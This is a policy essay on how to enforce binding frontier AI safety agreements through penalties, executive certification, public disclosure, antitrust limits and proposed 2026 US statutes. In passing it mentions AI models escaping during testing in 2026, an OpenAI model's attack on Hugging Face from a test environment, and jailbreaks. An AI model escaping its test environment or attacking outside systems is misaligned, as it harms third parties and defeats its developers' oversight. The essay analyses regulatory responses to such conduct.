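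If public bodies provide 5% of a developer's turnover at a 50% margin, a one-year ban from government contracts costs the developer profit equal to 2.5% of turnover, which is more than it gains from the early release. But officials may hesitate to ban a supplier they depend on, as the Boeing case suggests.

Requiring executives to certify compliance personally can make the people who decide bear some of the penalty. Otherwise, shareholders bear most of a company's fine, while the executive who approved an early release may collect a bonus for beating a competitor. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after several accounting scandals, requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports. Those who certify a report they know to be false face up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if they do so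 wilfully.

An AI agreement could not create a crime, but it could require a named executive to certify each release to the regulator. A false certificate could then be a crime under existing law, since false statements to a government agency are often already an offence. The certificate should cover facts that somebody can check, such as whether the evaluator had all the access listed in Schedule C. It should not cover whether a frontier model is safe, because nobody can honestly certify that, and a prosecutor could rarely prove that an executive who did so was lying.

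### What a court will enforce

An agency that relies on an ordinary contract can't simply write *g*/*p* into Schedule B. US and English courts refuse to enforce some sums the parties agreed on, because they see contract law as a way to protect the injured party, not to punish the other.

The usual American test is in section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law published in 1981. The parties may fix damages in advance, but only at an amount that is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and will not enforce it.

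The difficulty of proving loss helps the agency, since nobody can say exactly what the public loses when a developer skips a test. But the penalty needed to deter a breach depends on the developer's gain and the chance of detection, while the sum section 356 allows depends on the agency's loss. Doubling the sum because the agency expects to miss half the breaches is very hard to defend as an estimate of loss. A sum based on the cost of emergency testing and extra monitoring would be easier to defend, but it would probably fall far short of $13.7 million a day.

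English law is more flexible. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the clause imposed a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" in having the promise kept. In a case decided in the same judgment, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing, because the operator had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free and the charge had to be high enough to deter people. A public agency has a far stronger interest in preventing untested releases, so an English court might well accept a large deterrent sum, though it would still reject one whose only purpose was to punish.

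The English rule applies only to payments triggered by a breach, so a developer and an agency could try to avoid it by drafting the payment as a price. For example, a clause that let the developer release early in return for $30 million a day might escape the rule. This would be bad for the public, because early release would no longer be a breach and the developer could buy the right to do it whenever it was profitable, much like the parents in the day-care experiment.

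Setting the penalty by statute avoids the problem because the court enforces the legislature's decision rather than a private bargain. Other limits apply to statutory fines, but they leave much more room for deterrence than section 356 does. The AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The US Constitution bans excessive fines, though the Supreme Court has not settled whether the ban protects companies.

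The clauses below therefore assume that a statute authorizes the penalties. As before, the numbers are only illustrations.

> **Clause 14.** Each day of release in breach of clause 1 is a separate breach. The daily sum in Schedule B is 0.15% of the Developer's worldwide turnover in its last full financial year. Models built on the same weights count as one model.

> **Clause 15.** The Developer shall maintain a deposit or bank guarantee equal to 30 daily sums with the trustee in clause 6. If the panel in clause 5 confirms a breach, the trustee shall pay the sum due to the public treasury within five days.

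> **Clause 16.** For each day of release in breach of clause 1, the Developer shall also withdraw the model for two days. Before each release, an executive named in Schedule B shall certify that the Developer has met every condition in clauses 1 and 7.

The developer in the example would gain $411 million by releasing early. If punished, it would owe $900 million for 30 days of penalties and lose another $822 million in profit from a 60-day withdrawal. The early release would therefore stop being profitable on average once the chance of punishment reached about 24%. With the penalties alone, that chance would have to reach about 46%.

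## What must be disclosed to the public?

Under the model agreement so far, the developer sends its test results, failure reports and certificates to the agency, and nobody has to tell the public anything. Some secrecy is sensible, since a failure report may explain how to repeat the attack. But if everything stays confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the developer is keeping its promises or whether the agency is enforcing them. The agency should therefore receive everything, and the agreement should list what must be made public.

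| Item | Who would use it | Possible harm | When to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement itself | Courts, legislators, other developers | Exposes test questions or security arrangements | On signing, without those details |
| Test summaries | Business customers, insurers | Shows criminals which model is worth attacking | On release of the model |
| Failures | Customers, other developers with similar faults | Attackers copy the method | A short notice within a week; the cause after the repair |
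| Missed deadlines | Investors, insurers | Reveals that a flaw is still open | Within a week, without describing the flaw |
| Extensions granted | Anyone checking whether the agency is too lenient | Reveals how long a flaw may last | When the agency grants one, without describing the flaw |
| Penalties | Investors, other developers | Damages a company that later wins its case | After the panel has confirmed the breach |
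| Changes to the terms | Researchers, legislators | Reveals why an old test failed | Before the change takes effect |

Test summaries are the hardest disclosures to get right. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI testing with car testing, in which a US government agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. Nobody can misuse a crash rating, but a criminal who reads that one model gives unusually good help with dangerous viruses learns whose safeguards to attack. A summary could state which risks the evaluator tested, for how many hours, whether the model crossed a threshold and which safeguards the developer then applied. It should leave out the test questions and the model's answers.

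### How publication helps to enforce a promise

If an agency misses a breach or decides to overlook it, publication lets other people respond. A business that runs a developer's agents on its own systems can change supplier if the developer fails to make a repair. An insurer can charge the developer more, and investors can sell their shares or question the board. Research on pollution and share prices suggests that these reactions may be weak when a failure hurts only people who have no dealings with the developer, so publication can't replace penalties.

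Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk overall, not just on whether they meet the legal minimum. Good documentation can reduce an operator's exposure to lawsuits and make insurance easier to get. This gives careful developers a reason to publish, but careless ones have a reason not to, so most disclosures under a voluntary scheme would come from developers with little to hide.

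Publication can also affect how courts treat other developers. US courts can find a company negligent for not taking a reasonable precaution, even if hardly anyone in its industry takes it. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the boat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If one developer publishes that it screens all its agents' logs and what the screening costs, someone harmed by another developer's agent could argue that the second developer should have done the same.

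A company can also be held liable for false public statements. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, according to the California State Assembly analysis. That exemption would do little to protect a developer whose staff knew the statement was false. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies could uncover evidence that they knew. The law firm Baker Botts expects the inquiry to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over internal documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Once a developer's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over misleading statements. A company can avoid most of this liability by publishing nothing, so an agreement has to require it to publish a statement.

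### Evidence from American mines

There is good evidence from mining that compulsory disclosure can change what companies do. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records. These records were already on a government website, so the law mainly put them where investors would see them.

Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett (2017) compared mines whose owners had to file such reports with mines whose owners did not, before and after the requirement took effect. Citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the mines covered by the requirement, relative to the other mines. The safety improvement came with a fall of about 0.9% in labour productivity.

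The comparison controls for anything that affected all mines equally, but it would be misleading if something else had caused only the first group to improve. Mine owners also report the injuries at their own mines, so part of that decline could be under-reporting. Under-reporting is a less likely explanation for the citations, which federal inspectors write.

The scheme's reliance on citations is also the main obstacle to copying it for AI. Inspectors apply the same rules at every mine, so investors can compare owners, but nobody can yet compare AI developers' accounts of their own tests in this way. An AI agreement should therefore prioritize publishing facts that someone other than the developer has established, such as retest results, missed deadlines and the panel's rulings.

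### What California and Europe require

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. The report must cover the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The EU's Code of Practice asks for much longer reports, but these go to the AI Office and the public gets only a summary.

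| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Full text to the AI Office; public summary if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Report on each model | Published by the time of release | Full text to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Incident reports | Confidential; the state publishes anonymous totals each year from 2027 | Confidential |
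| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or anything another law requires | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain what it removed? | Yes, as far as it safely can | No express rule |
| Who holds the full text? | The developer, for five years | The AI Office |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told a hearing that developers would be able to redact their documents to protect trade secrets, according to a transcript from CalMatters. Developers decide for themselves what to redact. In California, the public can see that something is missing and roughly why, but the state does not automatically receive the full text. In Europe, the AI Office can read the full text, but the public may not know that anything is missing. An agreement could give the agency the full document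 and the public a reason for every redaction.

SB 53 leaves a larger gap in public disclosure for models that a company uses internally. California's legislators removed the risk assessments for these models from the public reports, and the state's Office of Emergency Services instead receives only confidential summaries. Yet the escapes of 2026 happened during testing and internal work. The law aims, according to Singer and colleagues, to generate evidence for future policy, but only officials will see the evidence about internal use.

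Developers' early reports under SB 53 look much like what they published before. The law lets a developer put the required information in a system card, a long document that the larger companies already issued with each major model. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contain useful details about outside testing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, both list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and kept them confidential.

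Outsiders have already used the reports to check whether a company followed its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published framework with the system card for its GPT-5.3-Codex model and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required for such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. No regulator is known to have settled the question, but outsiders could raise it only because both documents were public.

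The first reports under the EU's code are harder to judge. The full versions are confidential, and developers generally publish one system card for all markets, so readers can't easily tell what the code added. A short public version can also leave out a lot. For example, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 omitted the estimate of a nearly twofold speed-up.

### The secret framework of August 2026

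The US government has been more secretive than either set of rules requires. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. They met the deadline but did not publish the framework. The order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework as a whole. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

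Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release instead of early versions. A review at that stage would miss failures during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Outside experts could have pointed this out if they had seen a draft.

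Secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they don't know the terms. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even confirm that it took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but the public has little other evidence about that review.

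Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, reports that the government quickly produced 132 pages but redacted almost all of the substance. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

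In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reasons:

| Records | Pages | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications |
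| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| Messages to developers about "trusted partners" who may use a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The framework may quote the classified threshold, or officials may have classified the document later. Either could justify withholding a few passages, but withholding all seven pages is harder to justify.

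Parts of the government's case are reasonable. Publishing the threshold could help a developer keep a model just below it, and thieves might target a trusted partner once they knew its name. The government also argues that the partners' names come from developers' confidential customer lists. But none of these reasons justifies hiding who makes the decisions, how a company can object or how many partners there are. As of 4 December 2026, there was no publicly known court ruling on the government's reasons or official release of the framework.

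CAISI has become more secretive too. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior officials about reports of that instruction (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that the agency, since renamed, was still not publishing its research in November.

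A safety agreement should require the developer and the evaluator each to publish information themselves, rather than rely on the agency to inform the public. The Freedom of Information Act does not ensure disclosure, because it gives access to federal agencies' records, not to companies' own, and its exemptions are broad.

### Attackers and trade secrets

Publishing the method behind a failure can help attackers, because a working jailbreak can spread within hours while the repair may take weeks. The simplest solution is to publish in two stages, much as Google's Project Zero does with software flaws. The first notice would give the affected model, the severity of the failure and the repair deadline. The second would explain the failure once the repair had passed its retest.

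Some failures may never be completely repaired, so the agreement also needs a deadline for publishing the explanation. Otherwise a developer could keep its worst failures secret the longest. By that deadline, the evaluator should approve a version that describes the cause without explaining how to exploit it. Attackers will learn from even the first notice that a weakness exists, but they already assume that every model has some.

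Trade secrets need a different solution because they may stay valuable for years. Companies have good reason to hide their training methods and customers' names, but they also have a reason to label anything embarrassing a trade secret. Telling the difference requires reading the unredacted text, which an evaluator could do on the public's behalf. METR already has a similar role in reviewing Anthropic's redactions.

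US officials have a personal reason to be cautious about disclosure, since revealing a company's trade secrets without legal authority is a federal crime. If the developer consents in advance to the publication of certain categories of information, officials need not guess whether each item is a trade secret. The agreement should name these categories precisely, because a general promise of "transparency" would lead to disputes over what the developer had agreed to publish.

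### Does compulsory publication violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. According to the law firm King & Spalding (2026), the White House has also invoked free speech against oversight of AI models, saying it would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That was a political statement, but courts have taken a related argument seriously.

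In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies state opinions on controversial subjects. It suggested that the state could instead have asked just whether a company moderated those categories, without demanding definitions. In 2025 California agreed not to enforce the requirements.

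US courts are more willing to uphold laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A missed deadline or a failed retest fits that description well, but a company's opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe fits less well. A developer could compare a duty to publish that opinion to the duty that X Corp. defeated. The state could answer that the developer is describing its own product's dangers, not taking a position on other people's speech. The X Corp. ruling does not settle which argument would win.

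A negotiated agreement is safer from a free-speech challenge than a statute because the developer consents to it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication. His promise restricted speech instead of requiring it, but the case shows that a person can give up some freedom of speech by contract.

A developer's promise to publish information must be voluntary. If officials obtained it by imposing export controls like those on Anthropic's models in June, the developer could later argue that it had no real choice. The agreement should therefore record what the developer received in return and require the developer to publish only facts about its own conduct.

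Three more clauses put these ideas into the model agreement, with illustrative numbers:

> **Clause 17.** The Developer shall publish this agreement on signing, and any change to it at least 14 days before the change takes effect. The Developer may omit test questions and security details. With each release, the Developer shall publish the Evaluator's summary of the tests.

> **Clause 18.** The Developer shall keep a public register of every Failure in the medium tier or above. Within seven days of each event, it shall record the Failure, its repair deadline, any extension, any missed deadline and any penalty the panel has confirmed. It shall publish the cause within 30 days of a successful retest or within one year of the report, whichever comes first. The Evaluator shall first remove anything that would help a person repeat the Failure.

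> **Clause 19.** The Developer shall give the Agency the unredacted text of everything it publishes, and shall mark and explain each redaction. The Evaluator shall state publicly whether the redactions mislead readers. The Developer consents to these publications, and the Agency may prevent them only by a written order that gives reasons and expires after 90 days.

If the agency were to renew such an order, the developer or the evaluator could ask a court to review it. For Anthropic's August risk report, clause 19 would have let the company keep its exact estimate private. But the evaluator would have had to tell readers if the public version made the threshold seem further away than it was.

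## Would developers sign, and is a statute better?

The model agreement now has 19 clauses, and most of them require the developer to spend time or money or disclose confidential information. A developer that faces no investigation can refuse to sign. A public body that wants its signature therefore has to offer something in return, which usually means the public gives something up.

### What a developer could gain

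A developer might sign in exchange for protection from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a trade. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for injury or property damage caused by someone else's misuse of its models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate.

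Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. The commission might hesitate, because one developer's failure would then expose its careful competitors to lawsuits.

Ball points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that only about half the money awarded in US injury cases reaches the victims. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a developer can train its model to refuse a fraudster and can monitor for misuse. Ball's scheme would give developers less reason to prevent misuse. It would also take away a source of compensation for the public, since the fraudster often cannot pay. The scheme would not protect a developer whose model escapes from the developer's own test environment,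 so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered certified developers similar protection. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as having courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. That seems a fairer trade, because a victim with good evidence could still win. Either version needs a statute, since an agency can't sign away other people's right to sue.

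Developers would also like one set of duties in place of several. An agency could accept a copy of a report that the developer had already sent to California, but only Congress can override state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years and replaced the state safety laws with similar federal duties. Such a law can also remove state protections that have little to do with the federal duties. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, says the bill would have overridden California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data.

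Government business is a third incentive. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) suggests giving developers with good safety records priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data. Purchasing priority might lead the government to pay more or buy a worse model. Arbel also proposes tax credits for safety research, but concedes that such research is hard to distinguish from ordinary research, because many safety scores rise as models become more capable. He notes that workplaces in a voluntary US safety programme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. This is weak evidence that the programme works, because only workplaces with good records can join.

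Relief from a threatened measure has been the most effective incentive so far. Anthropic made its June 2026 promises while the Commerce Department was restricting its models, and OpenAI might offer promises to settle California's lawsuit. But when a case settles, the public loses a court ruling that could have guided every developer and the evidence a trial would have revealed.

### A model of the decision to sign

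In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira studied when developers would bind themselves voluntarily. Their model starts with two developers racing for a large prize, and each can take precautions or skip them. A developer that skips them moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

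Let *V* be the prize divided by the time that a careful race takes. If we ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way, a developer's average earnings per unit of time are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | *V*/2 | 0 |
| Developer is fast | (1 − *r*)*sV* | (1 − *r*)*sV*/2 |

Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster. Two careful developers earn 0.5*V* each, and two fast ones earn 0.375*V* each. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one earns 0.75*V* and the careful one earns nothing. So each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful.

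Two careful developers earn more than two fast ones whenever (1 − *r*)*s* < 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*

With *s* = 1.5, that means a risk above 33%. Developers in the model copy whichever strategy earns more. If half of them are careful and half are fast, the careful ones earn more only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, competition pushes developers towards a result that is bad for all of them.

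Han and colleagues then let developers agree to be careful before the race starts, with punishment for any that break the agreement. In a simplified version, a developer that offers to sign is careful if its rival signs and fast if its rival refuses. Two signatories earn *V*/2 each, and any other pair earns (1 − *r*)*sV*/2 each. Signing is profitable when the risk is above 33%, as long as the punishment exceeds the 0.25*V* that a signatory in the example would gain by breaking the agreement. Below 33% nobody signs, and developers remain free to go fast.

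The paper compares voluntary agreements backed by sanctions with punishing every developer that skips precautions, which slows development even when the risk is low. It finds that the agreements give socially beneficial results in every version of a short race it considers, whether other developers or an institution imposes the sanctions.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold in real races. The most important is that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk. If an AI system could kill thousands of people, precautions may be worth taking at a risk of 1%, but the developers in the model would sign only if the risk were above 33%. The model therefore supports binding agreements, but not the idea that developers will sign them whenever the public needs them to.

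The model also assumes that competitors know the risk and are equally matched. But Anthropic and the government could not agree on how dangerous one jailbreak was, and a developer that is behind may accept risks that the leader would not. The model also includes only two developers. With six, if one refused to sign, the other five could decide not to sign either. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for a similar reason.

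### Can competitors promise together?

The model is a reason for developers to sign at the same time, but US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Approval from officials may not protect such an agreement. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the court held that officials without authority from Congress could not excuse price-fixing by tolerating it.

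These cases matter because Dario Amodei has proposed a controlled slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk have agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. If the companies agreed on release dates among themselves, a court might find that they had illegally limited competition. Agreeing on how to measure a jailbreak carries much less legal risk. Ball warns that even sharing safety research could cause antitrust problems unless a government or private body acts as a go-between.

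The June draft would have helped a little. It would have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share cybersecurity information without antitrust concerns, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. But sharing information about software flaws is much narrower than jointly promising to delay a model.

Each developer could instead sign separately with the agency, without discussing terms with competitors. The agency could delay the most expensive duties until a set number of developers have signed. This keeps most of the benefit of signing together, though a cautious developer would still want Congress to approve the arrangement.

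### Contract against statute

A contract is much faster than a statute. Commerce and Anthropic settled 18 days after the June order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that followed the Obernolte and Trahan draft, would give large developers at least a year after enactment to publish a safety framework. A contract can also be more detailed because it can name one developer's test environments and monitoring systems, while a statute has to suit every developer.

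Contracts are also easier to revise. The panel in clause 5 could replace an outdated test within 14 days, whereas a federal agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing a regulation. This flexibility can also make contracts easier to weaken, so clause 17 requires public notice before any change.

Contracts also have serious drawbacks. An agency may be gentle with a developer that officials like and harsh with one they are fighting in court. Standard terms would reduce this risk, and the agency could publicly explain any departure from them. Secret bargaining is another problem, because publishing the signed agreement reveals the result but not what officials gave up to get it. An AI agency could invite public comment on a draft agreement, as the Federal Trade Commission does with its settlements.

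Repeated negotiations with the same few companies may lead to capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it supervises. Rotating the officials and restricting which jobs they can take after leaving would help. A statute does not remove this risk, because companies can influence laws as well. Anthropic, for example, is lobbying for a bill based on its own proposals.

A developer may also consent only because officials have threatened it. Almost any settlement involves some pressure, which is fair if the regulator has clear legal power to carry out its threat, gives reasons and accepts court review. Commerce met these conditions poorly in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that even a justified decision should not have depended on rules designed for another purpose.

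Contract law offers no good way to deal with a developer that refuses to sign. Such a developer can release models while its competitors wait for tests, and every customer it gains makes signing less attractive to the others. Separate contracts that take effect together limit this damage, but only a statute can restrain a developer that has not signed. Contracts alone are therefore adequate only while every important developer is willing to sign.

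### The federal proposals of 2026

Several proposals would create such a statute. Of these, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the government the largest role in testing. The table also includes a narrower bill on emergency shutdowns, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The details of the FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

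| Proposal | Coverage | Who tests or audits | Who can stop a model | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Models trained with over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Licensed private auditors | A court, if federal or state attorneys general ask | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The same models; main duties from $1 billion of AI spending in three years, and more from $10 billion | Private auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | The same; up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
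| Anthropic's proposed bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Not reported |
| ARI blueprint | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of training costs in a year | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Penalties, with no amounts given |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned $500 million in a year | No new testing | The Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |

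The developer in the earlier example gains $13.7 million a day by releasing a model too soon. A fine of $1 million a day would not deter it unless prosecutors could prove many violations at once. Even $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would be too little, though the FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime. The Kill Switch Act's $20 million penalty would be enough if the chance of punishment were above about 69%.

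Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft was stricter than the state laws. IAPP's *A view from DC* says it would vastly raise the maximum fines. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says it might be less strict, because the state laws do not clearly prevent a prosecutor from counting several violations on one day.

The proposals differ most on emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on a full one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the first finding was wrong and the hearing came late, the developer in the example could lose $617 million in 45 days. ARI's version would limit the loss to about $41 million unless the government went to court within 72 hours. Anthropic's bill protects developers most,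 because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before restricting a model, but a dangerous model could stay in use while the judge decided. ARI's sequence seems the best compromise, because officials could act at once but would soon have to show their evidence.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill would also prevent other federal agencies from stopping a model on these grounds. That would probably rule out another export-control letter like June's if the government's reason were an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, but so does any developer that wants to know which official can stop its models.

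These powers would not cover most of the failures that have happened. The powers in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill apply only to imminent risks roughly as large as those the state laws call catastrophic. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Fable 5 jailbreak clearly reached that level. The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during structured testing, which could include the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act does better on reporting, because its definition of an incident includes loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, even if no one is harmed.

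Developers also need to be held to what audits find. Bullock noted that the June draft would punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but might not make it act on the auditor's findings. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory, but the regulator may lack the staff to enforce them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts the new office's many duties with how little the Act does to set it up. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

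None of these proposals was law by 4 December 2026. Anthropic's text and the ARI blueprint were still proposals from outside Congress, and the Kill Switch Act was in committee. Obernolte and Trahan never introduced their June draft in its original form. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it had 11 bipartisan co-sponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

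The two sponsors have since pursued different plans. Obernolte hoped to pass the summer's bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would override only weaker state laws. She may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but they would need about 290 and 67 votes to override a presidential veto. A strict law therefore still needs either President Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

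### The case against new regulation

Ball argues that rules based on particular models go out of date too quickly. When developers learned to improve models' reasoning through further training, some of the new frontier models fell below the computing thresholds that legislators had already written. Thresholds can also become too low, so that a rule meant for a few rich companies eventually covers small ones.

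The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this by counting later training and by setting spending thresholds that small companies would not reach. But it lets the regulator only raise the thresholds. If better methods made it possible to train a dangerous model with less computing power, lowering the threshold to cover it would require a new law.

Another difficulty, which Arbel raises, is that researchers still do not know which practices make a model safe. A law that required today's favoured method could discourage a better one. This is a good argument against prescribing a particular safeguard, but a weaker one against requiring developers to test models, report failures and check their fixes. Those duties should help researchers find out what works.

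Clause 1 also delays each new model by 30 days, and Ball writes that "every month matters" in competition with China. If Chinese developers released equally dangerous models in the meantime, Americans would lose that time and get little protection in return. The agency should therefore run tests during development wherever possible, and shorten the wait for models that add little to what is already available.

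The government can intervene in AI even without new laws, as the June export controls showed. A developer could reasonably prefer a predictable 30-day test to a sudden shutdown of unknown length.

### A statute with agreements inside it

Congress could use both a statute and binding agreements. The statute could set the minimum duties and the sanctions, and require the regulator to negotiate the technical terms with each developer.

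| Subject | Set by statute | Set by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A duty to admit independent evaluators before a model's first use | Which tests they run, and for how long |
| Reporting | Which failures count, and the latest deadline | How the developer searches its logs |
| Repair | Power to restrict a model that stays unrepaired | Severity tiers and retests |
| Penalties | Amounts, and the right to appeal | Which executive certifies compliance |
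| Publication | What everyone must publish | How to remove dangerous details |

The FRONTIER Act already has part of this structure. The regulator would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and each large developer would write its own and have to follow it. The developer could still rewrite its framework, as long as it met those requirements and published a justification within 30 days. Under an agreement, changes would also require the regulator's consent. Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that stretch vague powers, so the statute should authorise these agreements expressly.

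The statute also has to deal with developers that refuse to negotiate. It could give each developer 90 days to reach an agreement and then apply strict standard terms to any that had not. Refusing would no longer bring a competitive advantage, and developers would have a reason to negotiate terms that suited their systems. Courts could review the standard terms, so the pressure to sign would come from a public law instead of a private threat.

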